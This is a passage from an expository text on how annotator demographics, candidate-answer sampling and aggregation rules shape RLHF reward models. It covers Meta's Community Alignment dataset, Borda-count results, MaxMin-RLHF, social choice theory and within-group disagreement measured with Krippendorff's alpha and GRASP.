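The choice of labels can considerably change how many people fall into each category. For DICES-990, a companion dataset with annotators in India and the United States, Aroyo and colleagues use five ethnic labels and count 66 multiracial people among 173 annotators. Homan and colleagues combine both datasets and use eight labels, including separate ones for South Asian and Indigenous people, and count only 11 multiracial people. Removing unreliable annotators cannot explain the difference, because the researchers removed only 13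 people from DICES-990. The five-label version probably put many people who fitted none of the other labels under "multiracial".

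## How the answers on offer limit what annotators can express

A developer could recruit annotators who match the population in every recorded category and still learn nothing about some of their preferences. Annotators choose among *candidate answers*, usually written by a language model, and they cannot choose an answer that isn't offered. The Meta study *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one about how healing takes time. If every candidate is secular, a devout annotator and an atheist both pick a secular reply, and the data show no difference between them.

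### How rare answers go missing

Developers commonly get their candidates by giving the same prompt to one model several times, or to several models. The answers vary because a model picks each next piece of text partly at random, and a setting called *temperature* controls how much. But each answer is independent of the others. If any one reply has probability $p$ of being religious, a set of four includes at least one religious reply with probability

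$$1-(1-p)^4$$

If $p$ is 4%, this comes to 15%. Out of 10,000 prompts like the bereaved user's, about 8,500 would have no religious reply to choose from. Replacing all the annotators would not change that number, because $p$ depends on the model.

A reward model can apply what it learns from one prompt to another, so it could still learn a preference for religious replies if they appeared often enough among the answers to other prompts. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured both what people choose from a wider range of answers and what models write by default.

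### What people in five countries chose

The researchers described answers on two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey:

- **Traditional versus secular-rational values.** Traditional values stress religion, ties between parents and children, deference to authority and national pride. Secular-rational values put less weight on these and more on reason, individual choice and social change.
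- **Survival versus self-expression values.** Survival values stress economic and physical security, and go with low trust and little tolerance of outsiders. Self-expression values stress the environment, gender equality, acceptance of foreigners and gay people, and a say in decisions.

In a pilot with about 200 people per country, participants could describe the answer they wanted if none of those offered suited them. Two of the four value dimensions tested stood out.

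For the main survey, the polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples were nationally representative by age, gender, education and region, and in the US also by race. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as "Who were the Normans?" and "Help me talk to my mom", and showed each person 20 of them. Each prompt came with four answers, all from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model. One was the model's default answer, and the researchers had selected the other three to represent the two ends of a value dimension and a balanced position between them. For 70% of the prompts, that dimension was one of the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions.

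Zhang and colleagues scored a secular-rational or self-expression choice as 1, a balanced one as 0.5 and a traditional or survival one as 0, then averaged each person's scores on each dimension. The distributions were similar in all five countries, centred near "balanced" and widely spread, with a substantial share of people in every combination of the two dimensions. These dimensions explain large differences between countries in the World Values Survey, but for everyday chatbot requests nearly all the variation was among people in the same country. Adding annotators from more countries would not necessarily add a new range of preferences on these dimensions.

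However, the individual scores are based on few choices. Each person saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, or roughly seven on each. The main analysis also leaves out every choice of the default answer, which Americans picked 61% of the time and Indians 35%, so a typical American had about three scored choices per dimension. If people picked at random among the three selected answers, 37% would average one-third or lower over three choices, and another 37% would average two-thirds or higher. Some of the spread therefore probably reflects chance rather than lasting differences between people. The averages over thousands of people are more reliable, and they show that many people chose traditional and survival answers when they could.

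The labels also fit the answers only loosely. For a request to explain quantum mechanics to a middle schooler, the "survival" answer mentions faster computers and better medical treatment, while the "self-expression" answer compares the subject to a cosmic dance. Someone who picks the first may just want a clearer explanation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that annotators may have judged the answers on other grounds and might have used different criteria for their own prompts.

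### What 21 models wrote

The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 models, without offering any options, and collected 20 answers per prompt from each. A judge built on OpenAI's GPT-4o compared every answer with the balanced one that people had seen. On answers the researchers had labelled by hand, the judge was right 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the language and the dimension.

In English, nearly all the models' scores fell on the secular-rational and self-expression sides of the two dimensions. Scores varied slightly more in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi. Zhang and colleagues call this sameness an "algorithmic monoculture" and report that the English answers align with only 41% of people's preference scores.

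The 41% figure is the share of people who scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions. It does not measure how often people like the models' answers. Americans chose Llama's default answer in most cases, even when three alternatives were offered. Requiring a match on both dimensions also lowers the number. If the two were unrelated and 64% of people matched on each, 41% would match on both.

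Zhang and colleagues excluded the default answers because these usually leaned secular-rational or towards self-expression, which gave people two options on that side and one on the other. When the default choices are included, people's scores shift towards self-expression, but many in every country remain on the survival side, and scores on the traditional dimension stay balanced. The direction of the finding is therefore more reliable than the exact percentage. The models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may answer differently.

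The more useful measurement for data collection is how often a set of four answers from the same model includes at least one of a given kind. Averaged across models, 15% of sets included a traditional answer and 30% included a survival answer. Raising the temperature did not reliably increase these percentages, because more random wording does not necessarily express different values.

### Negatively correlated sampling

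The models can write traditional answers when someone asks for them, so Zhang and colleagues changed the request. In *negatively correlated sampling*, one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the events that the first and second answers are, say, secular, then

$$P(A_1 \text{ and } A_2) < P(A_1)\,P(A_2)$$

With independent answers the two sides are equal. The researchers' method needs only one model and a short instruction:

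1. The developer asks the model for all four answers at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values."
2. The model writes the answers one after another in a single text. By the time it writes the second, the first is part of its input, and the instruction steers it towards something different.
3. A program splits the text at markers between the answers.
4. The annotator sees four separate answers and picks one as usual.

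When the prompt was "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", four independent answers from GPT-4o all began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. With the new instruction, one answer suggested that the user might need a break or some human connection, another offered to talk through the task, a third proposed five minutes of work first, and a fourth said that life is not all about productivity.

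Although the instruction named neither value, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival answer rose from 30% to 53%. However, 40% of sets still had no traditional answer, and 47% had no survival answer.

Both percentages concern dimensions the researchers chose in advance, so Zhang and colleagues consider their positive result weaker than their negative one. If ordinary sampling misses two of the best-known differences in human values, it probably misses others, but a method that recovers these two may not recover the rest. Wu and Bodhwani add that a varied set of answers may still miss positions people hold. A model told to be diverse can write four answers that nobody wants, or leave out a view that is rare in its training data. Letting annotators write the answer they would have preferred, as the pilot did, would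 reveal some of these gaps, but each judgment would cost more.

### Training on the old and new candidates

To find out whether the candidate answers affect what a model learns, the researchers trained on 5,463 PRISM prompts and tested on another 608. They prepared three versions of the data. The first had four independent answers per prompt from Llama 3.3 70B, the second had PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and the third had negatively correlated answers, also from Llama 3.3 70B.

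In this experiment, a GPT-4o judge made the choices instead of people. It simulated an annotator with a single fixed preference, such as always choosing the most traditional answer. The researchers tried to pass that preference on to two Llama models in four ways: putting ten examples of chosen answers in the prompt, training the model to imitate chosen answers, and following that training with either DPO or GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The same judge then compared each adapted model's answers with the original model's. A win rate of 50% means that the model did not move towards the target preference.

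These are the win rates for the larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, on the two values that ordinary candidates seldom cover:

| Method | Traditional, PRISM's answers | Traditional, negatively correlated | Survival, PRISM's answers | Survival, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 52% | 59% | 52% | 53% |
| Imitation | 54% | 71% | 60% | 78% |
| Imitation, then DPO | 53% | 82% | 60% | 85% |
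| Imitation, then GRPO | 59% | 79% | 62% | 88% |

The negatively correlated answers from one model beat PRISM's answers from 21 models in 31 of 32 comparisons, which covered four values, four methods and two models. The exception was the smaller model with examples of survival values in its prompt, where they scored 43% against PRISM's 49%. Gains on secular-rational values were modest, with win rates of 54% to 70%, perhaps because the original models already leaned that way.

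The judge replaced all of PRISM's annotators, so their diversity could not have helped here, and the judge still had too little to choose from. This is the clearest evidence that candidate answers set a limit separate from who the annotators are. On 120 hand-labelled comparisons, the judge scored 86% on the traditional dimension and 78% on the survival one. Its errors do not overturn the evidence for this limit, because they affected all three versions of the data, and the models learned its preferences well from only one.

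The experiment is much weaker evidence that people would like the results. The judge scored only values, and a model can improve on that score while becoming less useful. When asked whether organic food is healthier than genetically modified food, a model trained towards traditional values on the new candidates discussed "playing God" and the natural order but left out the evidence on health. Zhang and colleagues trained models towards a single value to test the data, and do not recommend deploying them.

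### The Community Alignment dataset

Meta then used the new method to collect people's choices and released them as *Community Alignment*. The dataset has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries as the survey, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Each comparison is one choice among four answers, so it yields three training pairs. In the first turn of a conversation, three of the answers are negatively correlated and the fourth is Llama's default answer. In later turns, all four are negatively correlated.

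The instructions told annotators to rely on their own opinion and ignore what the company might value. Annotators explained their choices in 44% of cases. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which lets researchers see how opinions differ on the same four answers. Most earlier preference datasets have one annotator per prompt, so they cannot show this.

Annotators judged some prompts they wrote themselves and others that Meta had a model generate. Meta told the model to avoid politics, human rights, and mental or emotional health, among other subjects. The bereaved user's message would probably have been excluded from the generated prompts. The dataset's coverage of many subjects where values differ most therefore depends on what annotators chose to bring up.

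Recruiting annotators was harder than recruiting for the survey. Meta gave a data-labelling company targets for age, gender, ethnicity and education, based where possible on who uses generative AI in each country, but the final group missed them by a wide margin. In India, 69% of the annotators were men and only 4% were 55 or older. Older annotators often needed help by video call to use the software. Everyone had to know some English, even to judge answers in Hindi or Portuguese, because the instructions were in English and the company checked explanations in English. In the US, 77% had completed post-secondary education, and about twice as many leaned left as right.

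Meta ran a second round of collection to recruit more people from the missing groups, and marked out a balanced subset of 2,215 people. That subset comes within 10 percentage points of the targets for age, gender and ethnicity, but Zhang and colleagues could not balance it for education and warn against treating it as fully representative.

In *PLURAL*, outside researchers Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) used the Community Alignment data to train a small Llama model for India and another for Brazil, then compared the models' answers with each country's scores on nine cultural dimensions. The Indian model came moderately closer to its country's scores, but the Brazilian one did not. They argue that Community Alignment records people's preferences among generic assistant answers more than the values behind those preferences. However, their test measures closeness to a national average,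 and the Meta survey found that most of the variation is within countries.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a later Meta study, measured whether annotators favour answers that agree with the user, a trait that nobody had asked the model to vary. In Anthropic's early helpfulness and harmlessness data, the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%. In Community Alignment, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The two answers were equally agreeable in the other 70%, so in most pairs annotators had no chance to show whether they like agreement. When the answers did differ, annotators chose the more agreeable one 52% of the time in Community Alignment and 59% in Anthropic's data. The lack of variation cannot explain this gap, which could come from the annotators, the instructions or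 the prompts.

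## How pooling, voting and group weights set the reward

When annotators disagree, developers need a way to turn their comparisons into one set of rewards, and most leave this to the loss function. Fitting a pooled reward model is therefore a form of *aggregation*, a rule that turns many people's judgments into one label, ranking or reward. The rule is easy to derive for a single pair of answers.

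### The reward gap for one pair

Suppose annotators from several groups compare the same two answers. Group $k$ supplies a share $w_k$ of the comparisons and chooses answer 1 at a rate $p_k$. Across all the comparisons, people choose answer 1 at the rate

$$p = \sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

Let $g$ be the reward of answer 1 minus the reward of answer 2. The average Bradley–Terry loss is

$$L(g) = -p\ln\sigma(g) - (1-p)\ln\big(1-\sigma(g)\big)$$

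The slope of this curve is $\sigma(g)-p$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(g)=p$, which means

$$g = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The groups affect the reward only through $p$. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) also concludes that, with enough data, a pooled fit converges to the average of the groups' choice rates, weighted by how much feedback each group gives.

Let answer 1 be the warm reply to the nervous presenter and answer 2 the blunt one. Suppose 70% of the comparisons come from people who choose the warm answer 60% of the time, and 30% from people who choose it 10% of the time. Then $p = 0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.45$, and the reward gap is $\ln(0.45/0.55)$, or about −0.20. The blunt answer gets the higher reward, although the larger group leans towards the warm one, because the smaller group's choices are more lopsided. With the same choice rates, this would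 happen whenever the second group supplied more than 20% of the comparisons.

If a model starts out equally likely to write either answer, even this small gap would lead it to write the blunt one about seven times as often as the other after reinforcement learning with a weak penalty ($\beta = 0.1$).

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) concludes from controlled preference data that averaging systematically under-aligns minority preference groups. That happens when both groups choose their preferred answer equally often. If the larger group chose the warm answer 90% of the time, $p$ would be 0.66 and the warm answer would win. But a small group does not always lose. In the example where the larger group chooses the warm answer 60% of the time and the smaller group 10%, the smaller group's preference wins.

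Averaging can also hide a split inside a category. Suppose half of the women choose the warm answer 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time. For women as a whole, $p$ is 0.5 and the reward gap is zero, as if they all found the two answers equally good, though none does. Giving women more weight would not reveal the split, because their combined rate is 50% at any weight.

One comparison per person cannot reveal such a split, as with the two sets of 100 annotators described earlier. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on voting theory and language models, two comparisons per person are enough under some assumptions about how preferences are structured, provided the developer knows which comparisons came from the same person.

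Real datasets contain less information than these examples because usually only one annotator judges each pair. One choice isn't enough to measure $p$ for that pair, so the reward model has to estimate it from choices on similar prompts. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, tested how well this works on 150 pairs of answers. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer, and the researchers compared these estimates with a popular reward model's predictions. The correlation was 0.80 for prompts with one correct answer but 0.57 for prompts with several.

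Padmakumar and colleagues then had a language model judge each training pair ten times, and changed the loss to require a wider reward gap where the ten judgments agreed. This raised the correlation for prompts with several correct answers to 0.63 and left the other correlation almost unchanged. The gain is modest, and the test was small. The method also relies on a language model to imitate human disagreement, which the researchers acknowledge could misrepresent some users.

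### Prolific annotators count for more

The weight $w_k$ is group $k$'s share of the comparisons, which can differ from its share of the annotators. If 50 women make 20 comparisons each and 50 men make 40 each, women are half of the annotators but supply a third of the comparisons. A quota sample prevents this only if the developer also limits how much each person contributes.

The Community Alignment dataset of Zhang and colleagues has 90,256 conversations, or about 25 per annotator. If all conversations were equally long, someone who completed 250 would influence a pooled reward model as much as ten average annotators. In *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), a dataset from an open-source community, a few "power users" contributed a significant proportion of the data.

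A developer with annotator identifiers, codes that link each person's judgments, can correct for this by dividing each person's loss by the number of comparisons they made. Other weights are possible too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_a \text{Reliability}_a \cdot \mathcal{L}_a$$

where $\mathcal{L}_a$ is the loss on annotator $a$'s judgments, and reliability measures whether the annotator answers consistently over time and across changes in wording and order. A person with unusual but stable views keeps full weight under this rule, unlike under a screening test that measures agreement with other people. Someone who is honestly undecided loses weight.

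Voting theorists usually require *anonymity*, meaning that the result stays the same if two voters swap ballots. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) leaves open whether AI developers should follow this norm, since some annotators may be more experienced. Ordinary pooling violates anonymity for a worse reason, because it gives extra influence to whoever did the most work.

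### Several answers and the Borda count

With three or more candidate answers, the pooled reward depends on more than the choices between any two of them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when something that affects people's choices, such as who is judging, is missing from the reward model's input. They call it *hidden context*, and proved that standard preference learning then ranks answers by their *Borda count*, a measure from an eighteenth-century voting rule:

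$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of candidate answers, and $P(a \succ b)$ is the share of comparisons in which people choose $a$ over $b$. So an answer's Borda count is its average win rate.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that ranking answers by reward is the same as ranking them by Borda count. When the loss is at its minimum, changing any single answer's reward cannot lower it, so the answer's average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking answers by reward also ranks them by observed win rate, which is the Borda ranking. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO produces the same ranking.

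Adding a near-copy of an answer can change which answer gets the highest reward. Suppose 55% of people prefer a warm answer to a blunt one. The developer adds a third candidate, the blunt answer with one clumsy sentence, which everybody ranks just below the original. The warm answer wins 55% of comparisons against each version. The blunt answer wins 45% against the warm one and 100% against its clumsy copy, for an average of 72.5%. The blunt answer now gets the highest reward, even though 55% of people still prefer the warm one.

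Language models often produce near-copies of the same answer, such as four GPT-4o replies that all began "Of course!". Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others, but the developer must first decide how to measure similarity.

Even without copies, the mix of candidate answers can affect how they are ranked. In an example from Shirali and colleagues with two equally common types of user and three answers, raising the third answer's share of the sampled candidates from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the other two. More data would not undo the reversal, because the Borda count itself has changed.

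The Borda count tends to favour answers that many people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. A developer building a single model for everybody may want this, but critics object that it rewards blandness. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. The pooled method ranks medium first, although short and long summaries each give users more satisfaction on average (1.33 against 1 on the example's scale).

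Siththaranjan and colleagues use a hypothetical college admissions chatbot to show how a reward model can miss the strength of people's preferences. Most of the students who give feedback are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% are well off and each lose 1 point of benefit from seeing the information, while the other 20% each gain 20 points. Students gain an average of 3.2 points. But only 20% of the comparisons favour including the information, so an answer with it gets a reward 1.39 lower than an answer without it.

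A better method of fitting the comparisons could not solve this. If poorer students gained only 1 point, the comparisons would be the same, but the average effect would be a loss of 0.6 points. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can reliably rank answers by average benefit from such data alone. They do not claim that the strength of people's preferences should always decide the ranking, since catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

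*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes recovering some of the missing information from how long people take to choose. It uses a psychological model in which stronger preferences lead to faster decisions. The method was tested on synthetic data and on choices between rewards available at different times. Reading time would complicate the measurement if people were choosing between chatbot answers.

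The Borda result also assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can score each answer independently. A real reward model scores all answers with the same parameters, so fitting one comparison affects others. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Ge and colleagues that, for a simple reward model of this kind, the fit can violate even unanimity by scoring one answer higher when every annotator prefers the other.

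### Majority votes and discarded answers

Some developers collect several judgments on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. In the first example, this would turn a 45% to 55% split into a unanimous vote for the blunt answer. The formula for the reward gap then has no finite solution, and the gap grows until something else in the training limits it. According to Halpern and colleagues, when many answers are compared, majority labels replace the Borda count with the *Copeland rule*, which ranks each answer by how many others it beats in head-to-head majority votes.

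*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined what is lost when a developer keeps only the winning answer. The researchers chose Malaysia because its people differ in ethnicity, language, religion and region, and a question there can have more than one reasonable answer. For example, Malaysia's independence can date from either 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed with Sabah and Sarawak.

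The researchers took topics from Malaysian forums and social media and used language models to write prompts and three answers to each. Twenty Malaysians took part, with three assigned to each of the 107 prompts. They marked each answer as acceptable or not, rather than choosing a favourite. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each accepted by two or more annotators, so picking one winner would discard an answer that a majority accepted. On a prompt about solidarity with Gaza at work, all three annotators accepted an answer that gave pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principles against career obligations.

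The 79% figure alone is weak evidence of cultural differences. Annotators accepted 625 of the 963 answers they rated, or 65%. If every rating had been an independent draw with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-supported answers. The result therefore shows that people often accept more than one answer when a form lets them, but not that different communities accept different answers. The written justifications give some evidence that communities differ, but Chua and colleagues present only selected examples.

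Three judges per prompt also make a majority easy to reach. If all three must accept an answer, only 23 prompts (21.5%) have more than one acceptable answer. On 44 prompts, answers tied for first, so the winner depended on how the researchers broke the tie. This may partly explain why answers in position A won 57 prompts and those in position C won 14, although majorities accepted A on 79 prompts and C on 73.

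Chua and colleagues cite other people's training experiments in which the handling of disagreement changed a model's behaviour, but they trained no reward model. A pooled reward model can keep the second answer, because it scores every answer and can give two of them nearly the same reward. Reinforcement learning with a weak penalty can then turn that small gap in reward into a model that almost always gives the higher-scoring answer. Still, ordinary comparison data would not record that an annotator found both answers acceptable, because the annotator had to choose one.

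### Raising the worst-off group

Instead of averaging, a developer can try to help whichever group the model serves worst. Chakraborty and colleagues' method, MaxMin-RLHF, learns a separate reward model for each group and then looks for the language model $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;F_u(\pi)$$

where $F_u(\pi)$ is the average reward of the model's answers according to group $u$, less the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. It works in two stages:

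1. The developer fixes the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. A program assigns every annotator to the reward model that best predicts their comparisons, refits each reward model on its annotators, and repeats until the assignments settle.
2. During reinforcement learning, the program checks which group currently gets the lowest reward and updates the language model to raise it. Then it checks again.

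The first stage needs annotator identifiers but no demographic labels. A developer who has those labels can skip this stage and fit a reward model for each demographic category.

In a small experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews but did not make them short, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was a favourable case for MaxMin-RLHF, because one review can satisfy both groups.

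For larger tests, GPT-4 played annotators with different preferences. Chakraborty and colleagues first trained single reward models on two groups in varying proportions:

| Ratio of group 1 to group 2 | Accuracy for group 1 | Accuracy for group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

When group 1 had twice as many people as group 2, the reward model already predicted group 2's choices no better than chance. The researchers then trained language models and had GPT-4 compare their answers with the starting model's on 50 prompts. Across three pairs of groups, the second group preferred the MaxMin-RLHF model's answers to the starting model's 56% to 60% of the time. The figure for ordinary RLHF was 45% to 46% when the first group was ten times as large. The MaxMin-RLHF data appear to have been evenly split between the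 groups, and ordinary RLHF on evenly split data scored 52% to 54%, so much of the improvement may come from balancing the data. The groups were simulated, without human annotators, and differed much more clearly than demographic groups are likely to.

A more basic difficulty is telling which group is worst off, because each group's reward model has its own arbitrary zero point. Suppose the current model's answers average 3 points for group 1 and 2 points for group 2, which makes group 2 the worst off. Adding 5 to all of group 2's rewards makes group 1 the worst off instead, without changing any of group 2's predicted choices. A developer can set the zero by convention, for instance at the average reward of the starting model's answers, but the convention then affects which group the training favours.

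Shirali and colleagues generalise this objection. They prove that, under weak conditions, a rule gives the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the comparisons only if it is a weighted sum of the groups' rewards. This excludes the max-min rule. They favour the plain average over users, but a developer cannot learn that average from anonymous comparisons either, as the Pell Grants example showed.

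Max-min is closely related to group weights. *MPO* (2025) points out that the lowest of several groups' rewards equals their weighted average when the weights are chosen to make that average as low as possible, which puts all the weight on the worst-off group. *APPA* (2026) takes an intermediate approach, giving every group some weight and raising it for groups that have done badly so far. It argues that a plain average can hide poor results for some groups, while training only on the worst-off group ignores the other groups' rewards and may stall.

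### How the grouping changes the winner

A max-min rule also depends on who counts as a group. Suppose a population divides into four equal cells by gender and age, and a developer must choose between two trained models, P and Q. Their benefits to people in each cell, on a scale that everybody shares, are:

| Cell | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Women under 40 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Women aged 40 or over | 0 | 0.4 |
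| Men under 40 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Men aged 40 or over | 1 | 0.4 |

If the developer groups people by gender, women and men both average 0.5 under P and 0.4 under Q, so P wins. Grouping by age gives the same numbers. But if the developer uses the four combinations of gender and age, the worst-off group gets 0 under P and 0.4 under Q, so Q wins, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Separate audits by gender and by age would both show no gap between groups under P.

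An average weighted by group size does not depend on how the developer draws the groups, so P always averages 0.5 and Q always averages 0.4. But this average ranks P above Q even though half of the population gets nothing from P. If groups of unequal size get equal weights, the result again depends on how the groups are drawn, because splitting one group in two doubles its influence.

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) imposes fairness directly on the reward model by constraining it to perform about equally well for each group defined by a sensitive attribute, such as age or education. The method extends to intersectional groups, but the developer must still decide which attributes to use.

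Using the finest possible cells is risky because a cell may look worst-off only by chance. If 300 annotators are split into 50 cells of six, and everyone is equally likely to choose the warm or the blunt answer, the chance that all six people in a given cell choose the blunt answer is 1 in 64. The chance that this happens in at least one cell is about 55%. A max-min rule could then train the model to please a group whose distinct preference is an accident of sampling. Clustering people by their choices, as MaxMin-RLHF does, avoids picking the categories by hand, but the developer still picks the number of clusters.

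### What social choice theory implies

*Social choice theory* is the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions. Its best-known result, Arrow's theorem from 1951, concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one complete and consistent collective ranking. Suppose such a rule must rank A above B whenever everyone prefers A to B, and must order any two options based only on how people rank those two. Arrow proved that the only rule that meets these conditions is a dictatorship, in which one person's ranking always prevails.

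Conitzer and colleagues describe the usual lesson as a need to relax the last requirement. The Borda count does so, which is why a clumsy copy could change the order of the warm and blunt answers. Once rules may use other options, many reasonable ones exist, and they can disagree. In Conitzer and colleagues' example, 23 people rank three answers:

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
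| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count, the rule behind a pooled reward model, puts C first. Instant runoff eliminates the answer with the fewest first places, here C, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Majorities also prefer B to C and C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Under the Copeland rule, all three answers tie with one win each. Ranked pairs breaks the cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority, A's over B, and puts B first.

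Arrow's theorem does not imply that these rules are equally good, or that one model cannot serve a divided public acceptably. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) acknowledges that the theorem's conditions do not transfer directly to RLHF, which fits continuous rewards to noisy choices. It still concludes that no way of combining different preferences is value-neutral, a weaker claim that the 23 rankings support without the theorem.

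The theory also takes the voters as given, so it doesn't settle whether a developer should count people, comparisons or demographic groups, or whom to recruit. Conitzer and colleagues treat this as a separate question and suggest drawing on methods for selecting representative citizens' assemblies. They also want the voting rule to be explicit. In one of their proposals, each member of a jury ranks the same set of answers, and the developer combines the rankings with an openly chosen voting rule before anyone fits a reward model. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) runs votes of this kind among simulated annotators under four rules.

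A developer can also use a *maximal lottery* instead of a single winner. This is a random mix of answers that no other mix beats on average when people compare the results. For the 23 rankings, it gives B 64% of the time, A 27% and C 9%, so C, the Borda winner, appears least often. *Nash learning from human feedback* trains a language model towards such a mix. Halpern and colleagues report that, under Bradley–Terry assumptions about how each person chooses, this method has the smallest possible worst-case loss of average benefit among methods that use only anonymous comparisons.

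Brodkey and Tamez (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that that guarantee covers the population as a whole and can fail for groups within it. If the groups do not overlap and the system knows which group a user belongs to, a developer can solve the problem separately for each group. Separate solutions do not work when groups overlap, as women and people over 60 do, because someone in both groups can receive only one mix of answers.

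## How much disagreement lies inside demographic groups

Quotas, group weights and separate reward models for each group are worth the effort only if people in the same demographic group share preferences to some extent. The typical judgments of two groups may differ (*between-group difference*), and members of the same group may disagree with one another (*within-group disagreement*). Both often occur on the same item.

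Homan and colleagues give an example from DICES-350, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 104 Americans judged for safety. In the example, a user talks of looking for a lynching tree, and the chatbot cheerfully promises to wait. Of the 23 Black annotators, 16 (70%) called the conversation unsafe, compared with 9 of the 25 white annotators (36%). They suggest that generations of racial violence explain the gap between the groups, but annotators within each group also disagreed.

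The variance of a yes-or-no answer is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of people who say yes. It is 0.250 for all 48 people and averages 0.221 inside the two groups. So about 89% of the variation in their answers lies inside the groups and 11% between them, even though the groups' averages differ by 34 percentage points.

These figures support the claim that the two groups differ on average. Whether a demographic label predicts an individual's answers is a separate question, which researchers have to test by trying to predict individuals' answers. The figures also do not establish that disagreement within a group is meaningful, because annotators who departed from their group's majority may have held a settled view, but may also have been careless or misread the question.

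### Measuring agreement beyond chance

Two annotators who label at random will sometimes agree, so researchers usually correct for chance. A common way to do this is *Krippendorff's alpha*:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement, the share of annotator pairs that give the same item different labels. $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if each annotator used the same mix of labels but assigned them to items at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

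Suppose every annotator calls one conversation in three unsafe, roughly the proportion in DICES-350. By chance, two annotators would disagree 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 44.4% of the time. If they actually disagree 36% of the time, alpha is 1 − 0.36/0.444, or 0.19. So two annotators can agree on 64% of the conversations and still have an alpha that looks close to zero.

GRASP, the method of Prabhakaran and colleagues, compares a group's agreement with itself to its agreement with everyone else:

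$$\text{GRASP score} = \frac{\alpha_{\text{inside}}}{\alpha_{\text{across}}}$$

The score is alpha among the group's members divided by a similar chance-corrected measure for pairs of one member and one outsider. A score above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders. If the score is 1, they agree equally with both, so group membership is uninformative about patterns of agreement.

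A score below 1 can arise when a group is divided over something that outsiders mostly agree on. Suppose 90% of outsiders call a conversation safe but only 60% of a group's members do. Two members then agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while a member and an outsider agree 58% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1).

Prabhakaran and colleagues use a *permutation test* to check whether a score could be due to chance. They shuffle the demographic profiles, so that each annotator keeps their own ratings but gets someone else's age, gender and ethnicity, and then recalculate the score. Repeating this many times gives the range of scores that meaningless labels produce. If few of the shuffled scores are as extreme as the real one, the label probably carries some information. Simpler tests assume that every rating is independent, which is wrong when one person supplies 350 of them.

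### Gender and ethnicity in DICES-350

| Group | People | Alpha among members | Agreement with outsiders | GRASP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 47 | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.071 |
| Women | 57 | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.916 |
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.262 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.752 |
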